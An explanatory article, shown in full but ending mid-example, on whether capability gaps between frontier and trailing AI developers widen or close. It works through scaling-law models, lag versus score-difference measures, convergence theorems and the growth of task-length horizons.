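# Do capability gaps between AI developers widen or close? Growth curves, physical limits and the spread of frontier models

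## What a capability gap is and how growth changes it

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other developers build models of similar ability some time later, usually for less money. The capability gap is how far these developers trail the leaders. Whether it widens or closes depends on how fast capability grows and how much of that growth other developers share. It also depends on how the gap is measured. A developer can stay four months behind for years while its gap in test scores shrinks and its gap in the length of task it can handle multiplies.

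A frontier developer, or leader, is one whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. The leader changes over time. In November 2026, for example, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests (*Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). A follower is any developer that reaches a given capability after the leader. Followers' resources vary enormously. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish large investors who push the frontier from "secondary actors", who spend heavily without trying to lead, and from academics, individuals and small projects with little to spend. Much of the theory concerns a fixed-budget developer, a follower whose spending on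 training stays constant. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) give this developer a budget of $1,000 and call its models "meek".

### Compute and what it buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation. By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

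Counting raw operations understates progress because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gains from better algorithms and data since a reference date. If this year's methods reach last year's result with half the operations, effective compute doubles every 12 months, in the terms used by *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. For the largest AI experiments, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute between 2012 and 2018, which is a 25-fold gain from better algorithms multiplied by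 a roughly 300,000-fold increase in raw compute.

Some of these gains come from shared progress, meaning improvements in hardware price-performance, algorithms and data that every developer can use. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. A developer with a constant budget would therefore see its effective compute grow 3.9-fold a year. The leading developer in their model gets the same increase and also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

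Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" lowers the price of a given result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" raises what a given budget can achieve. The leader benefits from this too, so falling costs alone do not show that anyone is catching up.

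Suppose two developers hold their budgets constant and one spends a tenth of what the other does. Shared progress of 3.9-fold a year takes about 20 months to make up a factor of ten, so the smaller developer matches each of the larger one's results about 20 months late, indefinitely. If the larger developer raises its spending every year and the smaller one does not, the lag grows.

To get from compute to ability, researchers use scaling laws: fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its compute, parameters or data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives separate power laws for parameters, data and compute. A later textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writes the basic form as

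L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are positive constants. The exponent α is small for language models. With the value that Gundlach and colleagues use, 0.155, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor. The word "law" is generous. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contains the warning that these exponents, unlike the constants of physics, are not necessarily universal.

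Loss also doesn't directly measure what users care about. Pilz and colleagues reserve "performance" for hard metrics such as loss and "capability" for the problems a model can solve in the world. They note that performance can improve smoothly while a capability appears abruptly.

### Lag, difference and ratio

There are three ordinary ways to state how far behind a follower is.

- The lag is the time between the leader's reaching a level of capability and the follower's reaching it.
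- The difference is the leader's level minus the follower's, on a stated measure at one date.
- The ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's, again on a stated measure at one date.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time between a model's release and the earliest date on which any proprietary model had reached the same score. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, and by June the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag was therefore 3.4 months, the difference 9 points and the ratio about 1.18.

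By the end of the year, the leading Chinese model was slightly less far behind in time but further behind in points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, slightly less than GLM-5.2's lag in June. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi, a difference of 18 points. The comparison is only rough, because two different people did the counting and Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests in between, which set the Chinese models back slightly. A difference in points can therefore grow because someone revised the test.

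Ratios need even more care, because they make very little sense for an index whose zero is arbitrary, unlike quantities with a true zero, such as operations or hours. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 has about 147 points and its earlier o1-mini about 137, a ratio of 1.07. Subtracting 100 from every score would keep the models' order and spacing but change the ratio to 1.27.

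Any single figure for the gap also averages over skills. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one "distance" hides which capabilities the trailing models cover.

The time a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped is a separate measure, which Gan (2026) calls catch-up time in *Agreements Have a Clock* and models for two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted, because most of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as it gets close. If both sides then pause, the difference in capability stays the same, but computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed after one year would therefore need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumed after two years would need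 5.7. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real country, but the mechanism by which a pause can shorten catch-up time does not depend on them.

### One lag, four growth curves

If L(t) is the leader's level at time t, a follower that trails by a constant lag τ is at level L(t − τ). The difference between them, L(t) − L(t − τ), is roughly the lag times the slope of the curve, so it widens when the curve steepens and narrows when it flattens. The ratio, L(t) / L(t − τ), depends on the percentage growth rate and stays constant only if that rate does.

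For example, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 for the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

If capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind always has half the leader's level. When the leader's models can handle eight-hour tasks, the follower's can handle four-hour ones. A year later, after three doublings, the figures are 64 hours and 32. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has grown from 4 hours to 32.

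If capability rises by a steady 15 points a year, a four-month gap is always 5 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the ECI has risen in a straight line at a similar rate, 14 points a year, since September 2024.

If the leader's level is 30 times the square root of the years elapsed, its growth slows but never stops. At year 1 the leader has 30 points and the follower about 24.5, a gap of 5.5. At year 9 the leader has 90 and the follower 88.3, a gap of 1.7.

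If capability levels off at a ceiling, the gap between a leader and a follower a fixed time behind shrinks towards zero. For example, if the ceiling is 100 points and the leader starts at 0 and halves its remaining distance to the ceiling each year, a follower four months behind trails by 13 points at year 1 and about 0.05 points at year 9.

| Leader's level after t years | Difference, year 1 | Difference, year 9 | Ratio, year 1 | Ratio, year 9 |
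|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months, from 1 | 4 | 67 million | 2 | 2 |
| 15 × t | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 30 × √t | 5.5 | 1.7 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Approaches 100, shortfall halving yearly | 13 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.0005 |

The follower is exactly four months behind in every cell. Some expect growth to accelerate towards a particular date once AI systems do AI research. In a row for that kind of growth, the ratio would rise as well.

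If the difference in scores is fixed instead, the result reverses, and the follower falls further behind in time even though the score gap is stable. On the square-root curve, a follower that stays exactly 5 points behind is less than 4 months late at year 1 and nearly 12 months late at year 9, because each point takes the leader longer to gain.

Even in the ceiling case, a gap persists if one counts errors. The follower's shortfall from 100 is 26% larger than the leader's at both year 1 and year 9. The difference between 0.20 and 0.25 errors in a hundred doesn't matter in a homework helper, but it could matter a lot in a system that runs unattended for thousands of steps.

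Real frontiers rise less smoothly than these curves. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, but a frontier rising steadily at 14 points a year would gain a little under 5 points in four months. New models raise the frontier in jumps, and it may have risen faster than its longer trend in those months, so using the trend to convert a lag into points gives only a rough estimate.

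### Two senses of "sublinear"

People who expect followers to catch up often say that AI progress is sublinear. They may mean that capability rises less than proportionally with compute, or that it rises more and more slowly over time, but the first does not imply the second.

Suppose performance grows as compute to the power 0.3. Performance is then sublinear in compute, since ten times the compute only doubles it. But if compute grows fourfold a year, performance grows by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5, each year. That is exponential growth in time, with a doubling about every 20 months, and the difference in performance between a leader and a follower a constant time behind would widen without end.

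Something like this seems to have happened with the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the time horizon responds to compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the training method stays nearly constant. The estimated exponent is about 0.454, so doubling compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. Compute and algorithms together grew fast enough for these modest returns to produce steep exponential growth. Two model families are thin evidence, most of the time horizons were imputed from other benchmarks,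 and the fit levels off a little at the top, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not call the result decisive.

Performance that is sublinear in compute can still grow faster than linearly over time, but only if compute grows fast enough. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute rose by only a fixed amount each year, performance with an exponent of 0.3 would also be sublinear in time, and would not double between year 1 and year 9.

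The same history can also fall in different rows of the table depending on the measure. When compute grows exponentially, loss falls towards a floor, which is the ceiling case with the direction reversed. A score that follows the logarithm of compute rises in a straight line, and a quantity that follows a power of compute, such as the time horizon, grows exponentially. The same models can therefore show linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon.

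### What turns on the answer

Capability gaps matter in practice because they affect who will hold frontier capability and how long they will hold it alone. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leader first reaching a capability and its spread to many others a "critical period", in which governments and developers can prepare defences. The length of the lag is what matters for that preparation, but the size of the advantage matters at least as much to a company deciding whether to outspend its rivals or a government restricting a rival's access to chips. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, argue that chip controls can maintain a lasting gap in some capabilities but only delay a rival in others.

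Gundlach and colleagues expect convergence because returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a developer on a small fixed budget eventually comes close to the leader. Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three of those authors, now limit that conclusion largely to measures that have a maximum, and expect leaders to keep a lasting lead on open-ended ones such as task length. Another argument is that if AI systems do AI research, whoever has the best models also improves them fastest. In Gan's model, the same compute yields ten times as much progress at the end of a takeoff driven by such research as at its start. All of these positions depend on assumptions about how long the supply of chips, energy and data will let compute keep growing, and a limit on that growth would change the gap under any of them.

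## The view that followers catch up because returns diminish

The argument for convergence holds only if a model's loss has a floor and shared progress continues, so that even developers whose budgets never grow keep improving. The leader gets near the floor first. Its lead can then be no larger than the follower's remaining distance to the floor, which shared progress shrinks every year.

Diminishing returns alone would cap the leader's advantage but not close the gap, which also takes shared progress. If the follower made no progress, the leader would settle near the floor and stay ahead by the same amount indefinitely.

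Gundlach and colleagues put this argument into a small mathematical model in which the leader's training budget grows every year while the follower's stays at $1,000.

### The loss gap, step by step

The loss formula comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which researchers usually call Chinchilla. If a developer divides C operations in the best way between a larger model and more training text, its loss is

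L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the floor, in nats (a unit of information) per token, and it exists because text is partly unpredictable. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the example of the first token of a text, where the best a model can do is to know how often each token comes first.

Both developers start at a loss of 2.55, which is 0.85 above the floor. Reaching that loss takes 10²⁰ operations, or $1,000 of compute at about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

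1. Shared progress in hardware (1.4-fold a year, in line with Moore's law) and algorithms (2.8-fold) raises the follower's effective compute 3.92-fold a year.
2. The compute used in training grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Dividing by 1.4 for hardware leaves 3.57 for spending, so the leader's effective compute grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold a year.
3. Raising these two factors to the power −0.155 gives the share of the distance to the floor that remains after a year: 81% for the follower and 66% for the leader.
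4. Both developers have the same floor, so it cancels when one subtracts the leader's loss from the follower's:

Loss gap after t years = 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

The gap starts at zero, grows while the leader pulls away, and shrinks once the leader has little distance left to cover.

| Year | Leader's training budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Loss gap | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
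| 1 | $3,570 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.119 | 1.917 | 0.202 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 1.735 | 1.702 | 0.034 | 7.2 years |

By year 10 the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the follower, but its lead is less than half of what it was at its widest. Even unlimited spending would not help the leader much, because the follower is then only 0.102 above the floor.

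The gap is widest at the moment when the two losses are falling equally fast. Setting the slope of the gap to zero gives

t* = ln( ln 14 / ln 3.92 ) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

The time until the gap is widest is counted from the year when the follower's budget was state of the art. For a budget of $1,000, Gundlach and colleagues place that year at 2017, which puts the widest gap at around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for an estimated $25,000 to $50,000, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap for a developer with that budget to peak in the early to middle 2020s.

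The formula for t* depends on the exponent but not on the starting budget. With the exponent of only 0.057 from the older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the formula gives about nine years (the paper says about ten). Pearce and Song attribute that low exponent to the study's use of small models and a loss formula with no floor, and to its omission of the parameters that represent the vocabulary. When they simulated the Chinchilla results under the same conditions, they got exponents close to the old one. So nine or ten years is probably too long, although 0.155 is not the only alternative. A later refit of the Chinchilla data gives 0.178, which moves the peak to 2.9 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found 0.093 in its own small training runs, which moves the peak to 5.6 years.

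These choices affect when the gap peaks much more than how wide it gets. With the growth factors above, the widest gap is 24% of the initial distance to the floor, whatever the exponent. If the leader multiplied its budget by ten each year instead of by 3.57, the widest gap would rise only from 0.20 to 0.30 and would come about half a year sooner.

### From loss to tasks

Gundlach and colleagues translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose subjects range from international law to religion. They fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

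Score = S / (1 + e^(−k(L − x₀))) + b

Here b is the score at the bottom of the curve, S is the total rise in score, x₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint and k sets its steepness (k is negative because a lower loss means a higher score). The losses in the fit are estimates, calculated from each model's size and amount of training data with the Chinchilla formula.

The gap in scores then has three phases. At first both models score near the bottom of the curve and barely differ. The leader reaches the steep part first and pulls away. Finally the leader's scores level off near the top, and the gap narrows as the follower's scores keep rising.

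Real work often takes several steps, any of which can fail. If a task needs p correct answers in a row, the chance of success is the single-question score raised to the power p. Suppose the leader scores 80% and the follower 78%. Their 2-point gap on a single question becomes a 4-point gap on a five-step task, where they succeed 33% and 29% of the time. The leader's advantage therefore lasts longer on longer tasks. In the fitted version, the widest gap shrinks as steps are added, mostly because no model in the sample scored above 80%. The fitted curve levels off there, so no model can exceed 33% on five steps. With a ceiling near 100%, a small gap in single-question scores would grow almost fivefold over five steps.

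Any test with a top score will show convergence eventually, so Gundlach and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on one. Adapting a framework by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, they imagine an ideal observer who reads human text and knows the probability that each model gave to every token. The observer keeps reading until it can say which model predicts the text better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of tokens is

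N = (0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19) / loss gap = 2.65 / loss gap

As the gap shrinks, the observer needs more text. Based on the figures in the table, it needs 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and 79 in year 15.

This is weaker support than it looks. N is only the inverse of the loss gap, so it can't confirm that loss measures the right thing. The numbers are also small, since 79 tokens is a short paragraph. A real reader would need far more tokens, which the paper allows for by multiplying N by a slowdown factor. But the paper also notes that a reader would need fewer tokens of specialised text, and many users want the better model for that kind of text.

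The evidence on whether loss can stand in for capability is mixed, and most of it depends on whether the models share training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, trained with different methods for stretching limited data, all fell on one curve of loss against average accuracy on five reading and language tests. Models of this size score close to chance on harder tests of mathematics and programming, so the researchers instead measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer, which is itself a kind of loss.

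*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked capability across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), provided the training data stayed the same. The relationship is weaker when the data differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with equal compute but different data get different scores on the same tests, and proposes giving some tokens more weight than others. Further training can also weaken the relationship. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of small models after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In three of the groups, some models with lower loss before fine-tuning ended up with worse scores.

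Rival developers use different data and fine-tuning, so their models may differ considerably in ability even when their losses are nearly equal. Average loss can also hide a model's lack of a skill that few tokens require. To use invented figures, if one token in a thousand belongs to a sum, and one model's loss is 5 nats higher on each of those tokens because it can't do arithmetic, its average loss is only 0.005 nats higher. Gundlach and colleagues accept this point and also use elementary arithmetic as an example. They say it is speculation that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls.

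### What the data showed

In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues checked their argument against the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They compared the best score overall with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The gap was largest in 2023 and 2024, then narrowed sharply, which they call a "remarkable convergence".

But a fixed price for running a model is a different constraint from a fixed budget for training one, and the paper analyzes the fixed price separately, predicting much faster convergence. A model that sells for under a dollar per million tokens may have cost its developer a great deal to train. The price data therefore show that cheap access to strong models improved, but they are weak evidence of what a developer with $1,000 can train.

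The nearest available test for that developer was to hold the number of parameters constant, as a rough stand-in for training compute. The result was inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the model. They say models with 7 billion parameters were state of the art in about 2023, which puts the widest gap at around 2027, so they would expect the gap to still be growing in 2025. Someone who expected permanent divergence would also predict a growing gap. Parameter counts were public only for open models, and newer small models may have had more training data or learned from a larger model's outputs, which makes size a poor guide to compute.

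*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) explains how competition could make developers' capabilities converge. It models developers that divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics to win head-to-head comparisons. Each extra unit of investment in a skill yields less than the one before. A developer that trails in a skill can therefore often improve with less investment than the leader would need, and competition gives it a reason to do so. The gaps shrink to zero if each round of improvement is large enough relative to the gaps that remain. This is a strong condition, and Raman and colleagues do not expect competition to guarantee it, because developers' total investments may diverge.

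Raman and colleagues use data from LM Arena, where users compare two models' answers and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the 10th fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were weakest. A gap that was 10 points larger in a category went with 4.8 points more improvement there at the next release. The ratings have no maximum, so the narrowing can't be due to models reaching a top score, although it could be due to voters failing to notice further improvements. They don't claim that competition caused the pattern. Their results make catch-up among well-funded developers more credible, but the followers include Google and Meta, whose budgets aren't fixed, and the results don't test whether a developer with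 $1,000 would catch up.

### A lag that keeps growing

The same model that shrinks the loss gap makes the follower later and later. After t years the follower's effective compute has grown by 3.92^t. The leader passed that point in year s, where 14^s = 3.92^t, so

s = t × ln 3.92 / ln 14 = 0.52t

and the lag, t − s, is 0.48t. Each year adds almost half a year to it. What the leader can do in year 5, the follower can do in year 9.7, and what the leader can do in year 10, the follower can do in year 19.3. With newer growth factors, Fogelson and colleagues have the fixed-budget developer moving along the leader's path at 0.55 of its speed, which still adds 0.45 years of lag a year.

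The fixed-budget developer's lag in years grows at the same rate however steeply returns diminish, because this calculation does not include the exponent. Diminishing returns only reduce the difference in loss that each year of lag makes.

This matters for the policy that Gundlach and colleagues draw from their model. They describe a "governance window" in which a few large developers are far ahead of everyone else, so regulators can focus on them and trusted organisations can work out safety procedures before strong models are everywhere. That window closes if it is measured by the loss gap. But for a particular dangerous capability, the window is the lag, which in this model grows with each new capability, though the window still ends. Fogelson and colleagues stress that when harm depends on crossing a fixed threshold, the fixed-budget developer may well cross it eventually, even if it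 never matches the leader's newest model.

The follower's distance from the error floor also grows relative to the leader's, from 1.2 times as large after one year to 7 times after ten. If a model's value depends on this ratio rather than on the difference, the leader's advantage grows without limit. The later classification of measures by Fogelson and colleagues starts from this kind of distinction between ratios and differences.

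### Two assumptions: fixed text and shared progress

The floor of 1.7 applies to human text. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by saying that predicting such text takes a limited number of abilities, and that larger models learn increasingly rare ones. Training on model-generated text changes what there is to learn, as does reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The follower is then no longer approaching the same fixed target as the leader. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are uncertain whether their model of convergence applies. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, repeats the caveat. This is a major limitation because reinforcement learning lets a model go beyond the human examples that set the floor.

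They similarly concede that in a contest, an opponent with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling ahead. It can look for situations its rival has never met, and a small difference in performance can decide who wins, as in a running race. But they argue that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play. That argument works for a game that could in principle be played perfectly, but it is much weaker for cyber-attack and defence or for business, where opponents keep changing the problem.

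Their reply is stronger on a different change in methods, the shift towards letting models compute for longer before they answer. They adopt a published model in which halving either training compute or the compute used to answer, and doubling the other, leaves performance unchanged. Under that assumption, using exponentially more compute to run a model brings the same diminishing returns as using more to train it. They accept that heavy use of compute for answering might turn out to be different in kind.

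The same research group has cast doubt on the assumption that progress is freely shared. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods and found that most improvements since 2017 helped little, and about equally at every scale they tried. They estimate that 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer design of current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Efficiency improved about 2.1-fold a year at the compute levels of leading models, but at 10¹⁶ operations it may have improved only 20-fold over ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

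The loss gap depends heavily on the assumption. With these two rates, 2.1 for the leader and 1.35 for the follower, the loss formula gives a maximum gap of 0.38 rather than 0.20, reached after 4.9 years. In year 10 the gap is still 0.29, more than three times the original figure for that year. This is a harsh case for the follower, since $1,000 buys far more than 10¹⁶ operations. It also extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters to runs about the size of those in 2023.

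Fogelson and colleagues reply that the loss gap still goes to zero as long as some progress reaches everyone, even though methods that favour large developers act like faster growth in the leader's spending and methods that leaders keep secret slow the follower down. This is mathematically correct. They also acknowledge that frontier models may pull ahead first and that convergence may take a long time. In the harsh case above, the gap in year 20 would be 0.12, still more than half of the original peak, and the leader's training budget would have passed $100 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the assumed growth in spending would have to end long before the gap closed.

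## The view that leaders keep a lasting lead on open-ended tasks

Falling costs can spread a capability widely without bringing anyone level with the leader. Pilz and colleagues start from the same shared progress as the argument for convergence, but they don't assume a floor. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms shift the whole curve of performance against spending. The same shift makes a given level of performance cost less (the access effect) and lets a given budget achieve more (the performance effect).

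Heim and Pilz illustrate this view with three developers on constant budgets. A large investor reaches some capability X first, then a company with moderate means, then an individual. By the time the company has X, the large investor has a more demanding capability, Y. Eventually everyone has X, but the large investor can always do something that nobody else can.

Dropping the assumption of constant budgets helps the leader further. AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and Pilz and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the largest developers. But their model doesn't specify the shape of the performance curve, so it can't show whether the gap between X and Y grows or shrinks. They also predict a lasting lead only if there is no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues work out what happens with a ceiling and without one.

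### Which measures converge

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, both starting from C₀. A measure P assigns a score to each amount of compute, and the score never falls as compute rises. The measure converges if

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t increases

for every starting point and every pair of growth factors with b > a > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures "meek" and all others "mighty".

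Their first theorem is that the two developers' scores converge on every measure with an upper limit. A score that never falls as compute grows and can't pass some maximum must settle at the lowest level it never exceeds. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores settle at that same level, though the leader's gets there sooner. Percent correct is one such measure, and the 2025 result on loss is a special case of the theorem.

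The second theorem covers measures without an upper limit. These converge only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, or

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C increases

The double logarithm arises because both developers' compute grows exponentially. Taking the logarithm once gives t log b + log C₀ for the leader and t log a + log C₀ for the follower. The difference between these keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in a measure equal to log log C approaches a constant. This measure therefore marks the boundary between the two groups.

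Fogelson and colleagues use growth factors of 1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for the leader's spending, so a is 3.8 and b is 11.4. The constant gap at the boundary is then about 0.6, using natural logarithms.

When compute grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in proportion to time, so log log C grows like the logarithm of time. A score at the boundary therefore gains as many points between years 8 and 16 as between years 4 and 8. Very few of the measures people track grow that slowly. A score that rises by a fixed number of points a year, as the ECI has since 2024, is far above the boundary. If the leader kept gaining 14 points a year, a fixed-budget developer moving along the same path at 0.55 of the leader's speed would fall about 6 points further behind every year.

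The second theorem requires that the slope of P against log log C eventually move in only one direction. This regularity condition rules out staircase-shaped curves, such as a score that gains a point whenever a model acquires some rare new ability, with ever larger increases in compute needed between abilities. Such a score could grow more slowly than log log C on average, but the leader would acquire each ability first, and the gap would return to a full point every time.

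Both theorems describe the very long run, and no set of measurements can settle which one applies to a real capability, because a curve that will level off at a distant ceiling can look the same today as one that never will. The unit of measurement doesn't settle it either. Task length has no maximum, but Fogelson and colleagues note that giving a model more compute to work on METR's tasks has so far brought sharply diminishing returns, so the same measure might converge as compute for answering grows but not as compute for training grows. They also prove that the same measures converge if compute grows only as a power of time, although convergence then takes longer.

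### One improvement on two measures

A model that errs on 1% of its steps is 99% accurate. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises accuracy by 0.9 points, and later progress can add at most another 0.1 points.

As in the five-step tasks of Gundlach and colleagues, small differences in accuracy compound over a chain of steps. If a single error ruins the task and each step succeeds with probability p, the longest chain that the model completes with probability s is

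n = ln s / ln p

as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive. For s = 50%, the chain is about 69 steps long at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Another tenfold cut in errors would add only 0.09 points of accuracy, but it would lengthen the chain to about 6,930 steps. When errors are rare, chain length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. The error rate can't go below zero, so it converges, while its inverse has no limit.

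Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to benchmarks. When an answer takes many tokens, the error rate is roughly proportional to the part of the loss above its floor. With the Chinchilla exponent, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. The gap between developers' scores closes as the scores approach 100%, but the number of "nines" of reliability (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the gap in nines keeps growing.

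A lasting gap may still be small. By the same formula, one more nine takes roughly three million times the compute. The leader would need about six years to reach that and the fixed-budget developer about eleven, so the leader's advantage would grow by one nine every 13 or 14 years.

Task length has grown much faster than this would imply. If the length of a chain rose only as fast as the loss formula allows, the leader's time horizon would double about every 22 months, but METR found a doubling time of seven months. With the same growth in compute, a seven-month doubling implies an exponent of about 0.49, which is close to the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated and three times the exponent for loss. The chain of steps explains why task length has no ceiling, but not why it has grown so fast. Either errors on long tasks have fallen faster than errors in predicting text, or the chain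 is too simple a model.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task that requires almost no knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, so a difference that was almost invisible on one step became large over many.

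This supports the view that short tests can hide a lead. But the same experiments showed a way for followers to narrow the gap without a larger model. When the language model DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly, it failed at four steps in one turn, while R1, a version of it that reasons before answering, managed more than 100. A follower that can copy such a method gets most of the benefit.

The experiments also contradicted the formula's assumption that accuracy stays the same from step to step. Models that answered without reasoning first became less accurate as they went on, and earlier mistakes in their context made further mistakes more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned first largely avoided it.

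Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar model to METR's data, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute, an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks about 70 times shorter than a day's work. If the task length that agents can complete at a given success rate doubles every seven months, they reach 99% reliability at any given length about four years after they reach 50%, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about two more years.

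Ord has since withdrawn the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better than that assumption predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Followers therefore take longer to become highly reliable at tasks they can often do already, and their success rates converge with the leaders' more slowly.

Why agents show this pattern is less clear. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same curve can arise when every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five leading models in an older release of METR's data, they were evidence against a failure rate that falls or stays constant during a task, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer release, the result depended on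 how METR had obtained the human times.

### A worked example with task length

Fogelson and colleagues use METR's results to show both kinds of gap in a single timeline. The leader and a fixed-budget developer start level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months and passes one hour in early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fixed-budget developer moves along the same path at 55% of the leader's speed.

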